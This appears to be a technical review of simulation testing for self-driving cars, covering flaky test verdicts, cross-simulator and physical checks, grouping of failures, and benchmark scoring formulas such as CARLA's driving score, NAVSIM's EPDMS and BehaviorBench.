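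|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1% | – | – | – |

In the last two rows, which use the same simulator and driver, verdicts were far more stable when the car was alone on a simple road.

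Some of these figures are doubtful. In a second experiment, Amini and colleagues compared the number of tests that failed at least once in ten runs with the number that failed in a single run. For BeamNG and distance to vehicles, the counts were 744 and 712 out of 1,000. The number of tests with mixed verdicts was also given as 744. If each of those tests had passed at least one of its ten runs, a single run should have produced about 670 failures at most, so some of them probably failed every time. For CARLA's autopilot and lane keeping, 611 tests failed at least once in ten runs and 203 failed in a single run. Only 60 tests were listed as having mixed verdicts, which is too few to explain the difference.

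There is other evidence that verdicts change, though. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 short CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a newer version of TransFuser. The number of violations differed between runs in 96 of them (44%). These may not all be mixed verdicts, because a scenario with one collision in the first run and two in the second also counts. In MetaDrive, which is a simpler simulator and was run with a different driver, the number differed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

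An unstable failure can still be real. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 tests with unstable results. In one, the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground, which is clearly a simulation fault. In 11, vehicles behaved erratically, for instance by spinning on the spot. In the other 28, every run looked like normal driving, but the car could hit another vehicle in some runs and not in others. Amini and colleagues would exclude only the first case, which is physically impossible. They are right to keep the 28, because encounters on a real road also vary slightly, and a car that hits a cyclist in some of them is dangerous. It is less clear whether to keep the 11, because the simulator may have disrupted the car's controller.

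Some researchers discard tests whose results vary between runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports removing 1% to 5% of tests from a dataset, depending on the definition of failure. Discarding them makes sense for training data, but in a safety test it would remove the encounters that the car handles only some of the time.

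Ten clean reruns do not prove that a recorded failure was false. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing ten runs in a row.

### A test that fails in 3 of 10 reruns

Suppose a recorded collision happens again in 3 of 10 reruns. The original run should not be included, because the tester chose this test for having failed. The best single estimate of the failure probability is 30%, but ten runs leave a wide range. A standard 95% interval has these ends:

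- The lower end is the probability at which 3 or more failures in 10 would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 6.7%.
- The upper end is the probability at which 3 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 65%.

With 30 failures in 100 reruns, the interval would shrink to between 21% and 40%. But if the car may fail this test at most once in 100 runs, even the wide interval lies entirely above that 1% limit, which is enough to conclude that the car has missed the requirement.

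The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the failure probability stays the same. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes this kind of flakiness from flakiness caused by state left over from earlier runs, and recommends starting each run from exactly the same state. The order of the results can suggest that earlier runs are affecting later ones. If the three failures are the last three of the ten runs, which would happen at random 1 time in 120, the tester should restart the simulator between runs and try again.

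Three rules are common for turning reruns into a result. "Any failure" fails the test if one run fails, "majority" fails it if at least six of ten do, and the third rule is to report the rate. Here is how often the first two rules would fail a test in ten reruns:

| True failure probability | "Any failure" | "Majority" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically never |
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% |
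| 50% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 70% | practically always | 85% |

If 100 different tests each fail 30% of the time and each is run ten times, the "any failure" rule would record about 97 failed tests and the "majority" rule about 5. Only the average failure rate, about 30%, describes how often the car fails.

"Any failure" is a good rule for finding weaknesses, but the number of failed tests depends on how many times each test is run. A test with a 1% chance of failing on each run has a 10% chance of being counted as a failure after ten runs and a 63% chance after a hundred. "Majority" is hard to defend for collisions, because a car that crashes in 3 of 10 runs passes. It works better when results vary because of the measurement rather than the driving. The failure rate with its interval is best for measuring or comparing cars.

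Reruns also matter after a repair. If the old version failed 3 of 10 runs and the new one fails none of 10, the repair may still have done nothing, because three failures spread at random over the 20 runs would all fall in the old version's ten about 11% of the time.

Reruns take a lot of time. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) averaged about 13 minutes each, so running 200 of them ten times would take about 18 days on one machine. Amini and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests have unstable measurements. The best classifiers found 76% to 93% of these tests, and at least 89% of their warnings were correct. A tester can use such predictions to decide which tests to rerun.

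### Repeating the test in a second simulator

A simulator with a fault in its physics, sensors or graphics can produce the same false alarm in every rerun. Repeating the test in a second simulator, built by other people, can expose the false alarm.

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tried this with PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. They built nearly the same scene, a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. A scenario counted as a violation if PeVi missed the pedestrian and the car came within either 1 metre of the pedestrian or a time to collision of 0.5 seconds.

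Pro-SiVIC sent data faster than PeVi's model could receive them, and about a fifth of the messages were lost. Borg and colleagues therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and kept the most common values. This is close to a majority rule and is reasonable here because the test set-up caused the losses.

The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, with similar numbers of violations. Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator:

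| Found in | Violations | Still a violation | Pedestrian now detected | No longer a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

Two thirds of the PreScan violations disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, but most of these disappearances don't show that PeVi could detect the pedestrian. In 106 of the 151 cases, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, because the two simulators moved them differently. A tester could adjust the pedestrian's starting point until the encounter is equally close in both simulators, then compare the detections. There were also 38 scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed her in Pro-SiVIC, and a disagreement between the simulators doesn't show which one is right.

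The two simulators' results matched better on the general weakness than on single scenarios. Every generated scenario in which the car was traveling at 72 km/h or more led to a violation in both simulators.

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used agreement between two simulators to score failures. They generated 10,260 roads for three steering networks in BeamNG and the Udacity simulator, and grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the two simulators' failure rates. The score is 0 if a network always fails in Udacity but never in BeamNG, and 1 if it always fails in both.

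They compared the scores with failures in a third simulator, which models the small Donkey Car. They did this once with ordinary simulator images and once with images that a generative model had made to look real. These are the correlations:

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, simulator | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulator | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
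| Epoch, simulator | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2, generated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, generated | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, generated | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combined score did best in four of the six cases, though mostly by a small margin (for Chauffeur with generated images, only in the third decimal place). It mainly protects testers from relying on the worse simulator, since they usually don't know in advance which one that is.

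The product is useful for ranking groups of roads, but it isn't a failure probability, since a group that fails half the time in both simulators scores 0.25. The rule also drops any real weakness that only one simulator can reproduce, so testers should set such failures aside for further checks instead of deleting them.

Some newer methods search for failures on which several simulators agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) is based on the idea that tests on which simulators agree should be less flaky. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports 99% validity for failures found by searching with the BeamNG and Donkey Car simulators together, compared with 62% for BeamNG alone and 46% for Donkey Car alone. Stocco also outlines a program that saves time by learning when a fast, simple simulator will agree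 with a slow, detailed one, so that testers need the slow one only in doubtful cases. *SimFusion* (2026) also combines simulators of different fidelity. None of these methods can expose an error that all the simulators share.

### Comparing with a physical vehicle

A physical test can expose such shared errors. Biagiola and colleagues treat the simulated Donkey Car as a faithful copy because *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) found that three networks produced statistically indistinguishable steering angles on the physical car and in the simulator. But the same study found that the cars' lateral positions differed for all three networks, so the simulated car is an imperfect substitute for the real one.

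Stocco and colleagues used the same physical and simulated cars and tracks as in their later study of pre-failure windows. They first checked that every network could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. Then they altered the camera images in 642 one-lap runs, half simulated and half physical. Most runs used corruptions such as blur, noise or fog, and the others used adversarial patterns, small changes to the image calculated to make the network steer the wrong way.

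| Result of the lap | Corrupted, simulated | Corrupted, physical | Adversarial, simulated | Adversarial, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 | 4 | 14 |
| Left it and recovered | 45 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Left it for good | 152 | 191 | 28 | 22 |

With corrupted images, the simulated and physical cars had a similar total number of failures, but the physical car recovered less often. Stocco and colleagues also scored severity by whether the car recovered and how early in the lap it left the track. The score was the same in 58% of the pairs, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

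False alarms were much more common with adversarial patterns than with corrupted images. Of the 32 simulated failures with adversarial patterns, 10 did not recur on the physical track. Eight of these came from Chauffeur, which failed in 8 of 12 simulated laps and none of 12 physical ones. For corrupted images, the published totals imply that only about 18 of 197 simulated failures corresponded to clean physical laps. Missed failures were the bigger problem with these images, since 25 of the 86 laps that were clean in simulation failed on the physical track.

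Not all of these differences come from the simulator. Stocco and colleagues trained separate versions of each network for the physical and simulated cars. They also ran each combination only once per environment, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating a sample of laps in each environment would show how much the results vary.

Physical tests take time, so Stocco and colleagues tried using the network's uncertainty in simulation to choose which laps to test physically. From the 86 clean simulated laps, they selected the 42 with the highest uncertainty. Testing only those would have caught 21 of the 25 physical failures.

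### Failures on generated images

Generative models can make a simulated road look more like a real one, but a failure may come from the generator rather than the driving system, as with the invalid test images described earlier.

Stocco presents an experiment in which Lambertenghi and Stocco used paired simulated and real images to test two generators, pix2pix and CycleGAN, on vehicle detection and lane keeping. The better generator depended on the task. The usual measures of image quality did not consistently match the driving system's behaviour, so a good realism score is not enough to confirm a failure. Measures tuned to each task matched the behaviour better.

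The lower correlations for generated images in the study by Biagiola and colleagues do not necessarily confirm this, because they could also result from the networks failing less often. On a set of ordinary test roads in the Donkey Car simulator, the networks with generated images completed 95% of the roads on average, compared with 69% for those with plain images. When failures are rare, failure rates vary less between groups of roads, and this alone can lower a correlation.

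A tester can check a failure on generated images by running the same road with the original images. If the car then drives well, the tester can look at the generated frames just before the failure. If the lane markings are still clear and in the right place, the network probably has a real weakness. If the generator has moved or erased them, the failure is a false alarm.

### Asking people

A failure can recur in every simulator and on a real track and still be harmless if the limit it exceeded is too strict. People who watch the runs can identify such failures, as well as dangerous runs that passed.

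In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) showed simulated drives to 50 people, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. The participants rated safety from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The tests used an out-of-lane rule to decide whether the car passed. Participants generally rated passing tests as safer than failing ones, so the rule partly matched their judgement. Their ratings also depended on whether there were obstacles and whether they could control the car's speed.

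Two of the paper's examples are runs that passed but look unsafe. In one, the car stays in its lane at 50 km/h but ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts. In the other, it runs a red light without leaving its lane. Both show that a requirement was missing, and rerunning the tests would not have revealed this. The speed bumps had unrealistically sharp edges that damaged the car even at reasonable speeds, so any damage recorded there could be a false alarm.

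The study used too few generated roads to show how far a car can drift out of its lane before most people call it unsafe. The people who rated driving quality in the earlier study agreed only modestly, which suggests that individual opinions are also unreliable. It therefore makes sense to ask several people, mix passing runs with failing ones, and hide which are which until everyone has answered.

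### Looking for the cause

The last check is to find out why the failure happened. This exposes false alarms caused by the test program or the oracle. Such false alarms may recur reliably and look convincing on video.

If only some reruns fail, the tester can compare the logs of two runs to find the first difference. Osikowicz and colleagues did this for all 220 CARLA scenarios. In 217 of them, the runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor data, so the divergence probably came from how the simulator started the scenario. In one motorway scenario, the collision was severe in runs where the vehicle to the right got ahead of the ego vehicle before cutting in, and milder in runs where it stayed behind.

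They also note a known fault in the collision detection of the CARLA version they used, which may explain part of the variation in collision counts. As with the collision sensors in MORLOT, the tester has to check the detector as well as the car. The variation may also arise because two runs of the same test can have different traffic. CARLA does not record how many of the planned pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place, so a tester should log every road user at the start.

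If the failure recurs, the tester can remove parts of the scenario one by one to see which are necessary for it. Delta debugging automates this by searching for a smaller test that still fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) deals with simulators whose results vary, which makes the search harder. Suppose a test fails 30% of the time and the tester removes a parked van. One pass is weak evidence that the van mattered, because the test passed 70% of the time with the van in place. If the van made no difference, the tester would need nine runs before the probability of passing them all fell below 5% (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04).

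### Counting distinct failures

Even when every recorded failure is real, hundreds of them may come from one weakness. Borg and colleagues looked for what PeVi's violations had in common using a decision tree, which splits scenarios by simple conditions. Of the 229 violations in PreScan, 181 involved a car driving faster than 68 km/h. Another 45 involved a slower car and a pedestrian walking in a certain range of directions, but some scenarios that met these conditions had no violation. A tester could therefore report the violations as 229 failures or as a few groups.

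The total depends on the grouping rule. Suppose a steering network leaves the lane on 300 generated roads, always because it steers too little in sharp bends. The roads have between one and six bends each:

| What counts as one failure | Total |
|---|---|
| Each failing road | 300 |
| Each combination of number of bends and one of five levels of sharpness | up to 30 |
| Each number of bends | 6 |
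| Each direction of the bend where the car left the lane | 2 |
| Each cause | 1 |

Dividing sharpness into ten levels instead of five could raise the second total to 60 without any new failures. Testers comparing two tools or two cars must therefore use the same groups for both and choose them before seeing the results. The groups in Biagiola and colleagues' method show how varied the failing roads are, but failures in several groups may have the same cause.

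Grouping can also combine failures that need different repairs. PeVi's violations at high speed might come partly from blurred images and partly from a sensor that reports pedestrians too late. The decision tree would put both kinds of violation in one group, because it uses only the starting conditions.

The most reliable way to tell whether failures share a cause is to repair one suspected cause and rerun every test in the group. Failures that disappear together probably shared that cause, while any that remain need another explanation. For unstable tests, the tester should compare failure rates before and after the repair, since some would have passed without it.

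## Combining measures and comparing systems

After confirming and grouping the failures, a tester may still have a dozen figures for each car, such as the number of collisions, lane departures and red lights run, and the share of routes finished. The tester needs a rule for combining these figures to decide whether a car passes or which of two cars is better.

Under the strictest rule, a run passes only if the car meets every requirement. This suits requirements that nobody would trade against each other, but the failure rate grows with the number of requirements. If a car violates each of six requirements independently in 5% of runs, it fails about 26% of runs (1 − 0.95⁶). The rule also ignores severity, so hitting a pedestrian counts the same as arriving ten seconds late.

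Keeping a separate count for each requirement avoids this, but each car often does better than the others on some requirements. Designers can instead combine the measures into a single score by adding or multiplying its parts. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that the whole score is zero if any multiplied part is zero, while added parts allow trade-offs, such as less comfort for more progress.

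### Margins from a temporal-logic formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. In it, "always stay within 0.8 metres of the centre" becomes

□ (|y| ≤ 0.8)

where y is the lateral position in metres and □ means "at every moment". The formula is either true or false for a given run. A signed margin also shows by how much the run passed or failed:

margin = smallest value of 0.8 − |y| during the run

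Here is a short trace:

| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral position (m) | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Distance left (m) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The car passed with a margin of 0.05 metres. If it had been 1.20 metres off centre at 3 seconds, the margin would have been −0.40 metres and the run would have failed. If a requirement must hold "at some point" instead of "always", the margin is the largest value during the run.

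To join two requirements with "and", the tester takes the smaller of their margins. This works only if the numbers are comparable. Suppose the time to collision must also stay at or above 1.5 seconds:

| | Lane margin | Time margin | Smaller number, using metres | Smaller number, using centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.05 m | 0.60 s | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Run 2 | 0.30 m | 0.15 s | 0.15 | 0.15 |

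Run 2 looks safer when distance is measured in metres, and run 1 looks safer when it is measured in centimetres, although the driving is the same. The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a reference value. Dividing by the limits (0.8 metres and 1.5 seconds) gives 0.06 for run 1 and 0.10 for run 2, so run 2 looks safer. But dividing the time margin by 5 seconds instead lowers run 2 to 0.03, and run 1 looks safer again. Scaling removes the units, but the tester still has to decide how many seconds of margin should count as much as one metre.

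Scaling never changes the sign of the combined margin, so it does not affect the pass-or-fail verdict. It does matter when testers rank runs by margin, or when a search program uses the margin to find runs closer to failure.

### The CARLA driving score

The CARLA leaderboard ranks driving systems on simulated routes. The driving score for one route is

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, set

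P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for that type. Under the older rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied P by a fixed factor instead.

| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 | P after one, in 2.1 | P after one, in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
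| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Taking over 4 minutes in a blocked scenario | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic adds up to 0.40 for each quarter of the route, and any stretch driven off the road earns no credit. A route ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or does nothing for 180 seconds. (The sample output on the 2.1 page gives P as 0.8 after a single red light, which fits neither version, so anyone checking a result should recompute it from the listed infractions.)

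A single infraction lowers the score by about the same amount in both versions, but repeated infractions lower it less in version 2.1. After five collisions with vehicles, P is 0.22 in version 2.1 and 0.08 in version 2.0. CARLA introduced the new formula in March 2025 and advises against comparing scores across the two versions.

The reason for the change was that teams had found it best to stop driving. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out why. Suppose a car's infractions multiply its penalty factor by I on every kilometre. If it stops after a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, its expected score under the old rules is about

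100 · x · I^(xL)

which is highest at x = −1 / (L · ln I). For their own system, a version of TransFuser++, they estimated I at 0.43 and L at 10.3 kilometres, so the best place to stop was 11.5% of the way along, after about 1.2 kilometres. In simulation, the system scored 0.96 when it drove as far as it could (69% of the route on average) and 5.10 when it stopped early on purpose. The driving ability was the same both times.

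Under the new formula, continuing to drive always raises the expected score, though often only slightly. If all of that system's infractions were collisions with vehicles, it would have about 1.65 per kilometre. By a rough calculation, it would score 4.9 if it stopped after 1.2 kilometres and 7.8 if it finished the route with about 17 collisions.

The overall driving score is the mean of the route scores, which generally differs from mean completion multiplied by the mean penalty factor. A car that finishes one route but hits a pedestrian (50 points) and covers 10% of another without an infraction (10 points) has a driving score of 30. Multiplying its mean completion of 55% by its mean penalty factor of 0.75 would give about 41.

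### NAVSIM's planning score

NAVSIM scores a plan for the next four seconds instead of a whole drive. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which NAVSIM's second version uses. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) still uses EPDMS as the main measure for that version.

| Component | Possible values | Role |
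|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0, ½ or 1 | multiplied |
| Stays on the drivable area | 0 or 1 | multiplied |
| Drives in the right direction | 0, ½ or 1 | multiplied |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0 or 1 | multiplied |
| Progress | 0 to 1 | averaged, weight 5 |
| Time to collision | 0 or 1 | averaged, weight 5 |
| Lane keeping | 0 or 1 | averaged, weight 2 |
| Comfort, given the car's earlier motion | 0 or 1 | averaged, weight 2 |
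| Extended comfort | 0 or 1 | averaged, weight 2 |

*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that extended comfort compares successive plans and fails if their acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) differs too much.

The weights add up to 16. A plan with a progress of 0.8 and full marks on everything else scores (4 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.94. Failing lane keeping lowers this to 0.81. If the plan instead makes the car hit a fixed object, the score halves to 0.47, and if the car hits another vehicle through its own fault, the score is 0. Lane keeping has a weight of 2 and progress a weight of 5, so a planner that drifts off centre can offset the loss with 40 percentage points more progress.

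The original NAVSIM score multiplied only the collision and drivable-area components and gave driving direction no weight. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this on 42 pairs of plans. The plans in each pair matched closely on everything the score measured, but one drove against traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The mean scores of the two groups differed by 0.00002. In the new score, driving the wrong way can reduce the result to zero.

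Cao and colleagues also added a filter that gives the planner full marks on any component where the human driver in the recording scored zero. This avoids failing a planner for briefly using the opposite lane to get past an obstacle, as the human did. But it also excuses a planner that drives the wrong way for longer than necessary in the same scene. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes the filter as applying to every component, while Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS metrics*, the documentation of an open-source driving project, exempts extended comfort from it.

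In the full two-stage test, the planner plans once from a real recording and then again from several computer-generated views around the place where the human driver ended up. Views count more the closer they are to where the first plan would have taken the car, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between a reduced version of this score and closed-loop results.

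A reported EPDMS means little without the test set and the number of stages. Zhu and colleagues report that the optimised ReCogDrive-2B planner scored 0.854 on the ordinary test scenes with one stage and 0.270 on a harder set with two stages. *DriveFuture* (2026) also distinguishes two variants of the score, one marked with an asterisk.

### Three cars and five rankings

Suppose three cars attempt the same 20 simulated routes of 2 kilometres each. Car A finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each. Car B finishes 11 routes without an infraction and never leaves the start on the other nine. Car C stops after 200 metres on every route and hits a vehicle on five of them.

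| Measure | Car A | Car B | Car C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (CARLA 2.1) | 58.8 | 55.0 | 9.0 | A, B, C |
| Success rate: reached the destination | 100% | 55% | 0% | A, B, C |
| Success rate: reached it without infractions | 0% | 55% | 0% | B, then A and C |
| Collisions per route | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | B, C, A |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | B, A, C |

Researchers use both definitions of success rate. Aich and colleagues count a route as a success if the car completes it. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), the Bench2Drive benchmark also requires the car to arrive in time and without traffic violations. Car A succeeds on every route under the first definition and on none under the second.

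A's driving score is less than four points higher than B's, and that lead depends on what A hits. If every collision were with a pedestrian, A would score 50 and B would rank higher. Someone choosing a car for public roads would reject A either way, since it has a collision every 2 kilometres. B is useless as a taxi but may be closer to a safe product, depending on why it doesn't start.

Car C shows why collisions per route can mislead. It has a quarter of A's collisions per route only because it covers a tenth of the distance, and it collides two and a half times as often per kilometre.

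### Ranking 474 student projects by three oracles

Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020), in *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, found that such disagreements also occur between oracles used in practice. They developed a small programming language for writing oracles, so that different oracles can score the same recorded drives. It can express rules about speeding or reaching the destination, and rules that depend on duration or order, such as driving on a line for more than three seconds, or braking for at least two seconds before a collision.

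They then wrote three existing oracles in this language: the grading rubric of an online course on self-driving cars, the scoring rules of the 2019 CARLA Challenge, and the test rules of Baidu's Apollo. They used each oracle to rank 474 student solutions to the course's path-planning project by average score over 30 runs. The rankings correlated strongly for one pair of oracles but only moderately for the other two pairs.

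If "moderately" means a correlation of about 0.6, then under the bell-curve formula used earlier for model errors, two such oracles would disagree roughly 30% of the time about which of two random projects is better. Student projects probably differ more in quality than the leading systems on a benchmark do, so oracles may agree even less about those systems.

### A benchmark that separates safety from style

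In May 2026, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, presented BehaviorBench, which tests planners in simulated traffic based on real recordings. It has 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios and 1,000 "interactive" ones with dense traffic, merges and blocked lanes. Each scenario gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = outcome × (0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · alignment + 0.3 · centring)

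The outcome is 1 if the car reaches its goal without an at-fault collision and without leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The other parts describe how it drove:

- Comfort falls with every time step in which acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² or jerk exceeds 5 m/s³.
- Alignment is the share of time in which the car points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction.
- Centring is 1 minus the average distance from the lane centre divided by 2 metres (or 0, if the average is more than 2 metres).

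The fault rules use positions and speeds at contact. A stationary car is never at fault. A moving car is at fault if it runs into a stationary vehicle or a vehicle ahead of it. For contact from the side or from behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. A moving car is at fault in any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

These results are for three planners in the interactive scenarios, where the surrounding vehicles replay their recorded movements. PDM is the rule-based planner that did well on nuPlan. PPO is a network trained by reinforcement learning in traffic made up of copies of itself. The hybrid uses PDM and switches to PPO when PDM finds no acceptable plan.

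| Measure | PDM | PPO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 3.1% | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Left the road | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Reached the goal | 21.2% | 63.7% | 70.2% |
| Comfort | 89 | 29 | 45 |
| Alignment | 95 | 72 | 85 |
| Centring | 95 | 64 | 80 |
| Score (out of 100) | 20.7 | 39.7 | 54.3 |

(Averaged over three training runs, PPO scores 37 and the hybrid 52.)

PPO causes nearly seven times as many collisions as PDM and gets almost twice the score. It also drives roughly and is about 0.7 metres from the lane centre on average (a centring score of 64), compared with 0.1 metres for PDM. PPO scores higher because it reaches three times as many goals. PDM often gets stuck because it cannot change lanes, and the formula gives a scenario zero whether the car waits safely or crashes.

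The weights have little effect on this ranking. Even with all the weight on comfort, PPO's worst measure, the two planners would roughly tie. The choice to give no points unless a planner reaches the goal determines the ranking. A tester who first ruled out planners with at-fault collisions in more than 5% of scenarios would reject both PPO and the hybrid, the planner with the highest score.

The separate figures also show that PPO had learned to drive mainly among copies of itself. In the interactive scenarios, it had at-fault collisions in 0.5% of runs when PPO also controlled the other vehicles, 4.0% when they followed the simple car-following rule IDM, and 21.2% when they replayed recordings. The last figure may overstate the problem, because a replayed vehicle never brakes for the car under test, whereas a person often would. But IDM vehicles react, and the collision rate with them was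 still eight times as high as when PPO controlled the other vehicles.

BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so a planner that ignored red lights in real traffic could still get a good score.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

- **Routes.** Car B's clean record covers only the 11 routes it finished, which may have been the easy ones. On those same routes car A had 11 collisions, so in this case B is still safer. On BehaviorBench's random scenarios with replayed traffic, PDM scores slightly higher than PPO (57 to 54), the reverse of the interactive ones.
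- **Traffic.** Both systems should meet the same kinds of drivers, and preferably several kinds, since one system may have trained with the kind used in the test.
- **Distance.** If one system stops early, as car C does, the report should give failures per kilometre as well as per route.
- **Limits.** This includes the version of the scoring rules, the definition of success, and any tolerance for lane position or speed.
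- **Detection method.** Both systems need the same way of detecting collisions, which the original MORLOT comparison apparently lacked. Testers also have to agree on how to count software crashes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports that the CARLA leaderboard of the time silently gave a driving score of 0 to any route on which the software crashed.
- **Number of runs.** Zimmerlin and colleagues saw identical systems differ by more than one point on the CARLA leaderboard. They also report that removing redundant training data raised their score there from 5.2 to 5.6, which is well within that variation.

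Comparing two systems often takes more runs than people expect. A tester needs about 430 independent runs of each car to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that collides in 10% of runs and one that collides in 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Unstable verdicts increase the number further.

Results for planners that output a path also depend on how the simulator turns that path into motion. Zhu and colleagues tested the original and optimised versions of several planners in 288 scenes, using two set-ups. In one, a controller steered a simulated car along the planned path. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car where the plan put it. The planner made a new plan every half second in both. Optimisation raised ReCogDrive-2B's score from 0.58 to 0.80 with the controller but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.45 with playback. For Qwen-Drive, another planner,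 the number of times the car left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback. A developer who used only one set-up would therefore have judged optimisation helpful or harmful to these two planners depending on which one they chose.

The choice of scenarios also affects how easily differences between systems can be seen. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) noted that system versions differ most visibly near the limits of what a car can safely manage, for example where emergency braking may only just avoid a collision.

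### One score or several figures

Competition organizers need a single score to name a winner, and developers need one to choose automatically among thousands of candidate plans. Fixing the scoring formula in advance also stops developers from picking whichever measure makes their system look best.

The main objection to a combined score is that systems that drive very differently can get nearly the same result. On interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenarios, Distelzweig and colleagues report 41.7 for PDM and 42.1 for PPO. PDM scored 94 for comfort and PPO scored 11. PDM also got full marks for driving in the right direction, while PPO got 61. PPO made up for this by getting much further along its routes.

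Separate results can also help identify a specific repair. On Bench2Drive, Zimmerlin and colleagues' system succeeded on 67% of routes, twice the rate of the next best learned system. But it scored only 40% in the "giving way" category, where two much weaker systems scored 50%. One likely reason is that it had no rear camera and could not distinguish an approaching ambulance from other vehicles using lidar alone.

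Weights are also hard to justify. ORNL, a US national laboratory, found that people's ratings of simulated drivers varied widely. Its researchers explain that people recognise bad driving but are not trained to score it, or to rank weaving against speeding or driving in the wrong lane. CARLA's coefficients make one collision with a pedestrian equal to running four stop signs, and there is no obvious way to check whether that is right.

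Separate figures can mislead too. NAVSIM sets progress to zero for any plan that collides or leaves the road. When developers optimised a planner called NoRD, its average progress rose. Zhu and colleagues found that it rose because about 11 percentage points more of its plans avoided those failures. Among plans that avoided them, progress had hardly changed. Thresholds can also hide differences between planners. Only 0.14% of the plans Zhu and colleagues evaluated failed the comfort check, so it hardly distinguished one planner from another. They recommend publishing the underlying measurements, such as peak jerk, along with the pass rates.

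None of the scores in this section has an agreed pass mark. Song and colleagues, who worked with 21 practitioners at Volvo Cars, name the lack of established acceptance criteria as one reason why testing automated driving is hard, but they propose no pass limits. The practitioners mostly asked how to show that testing is complete, and they left open what coverage to aim for and how to measure it. They also wanted a common framework for comparing test methods. This evidence comes from one company, but practitioners at an experienced manufacturer would presumably have mentioned an agreed pass mark if there were one.

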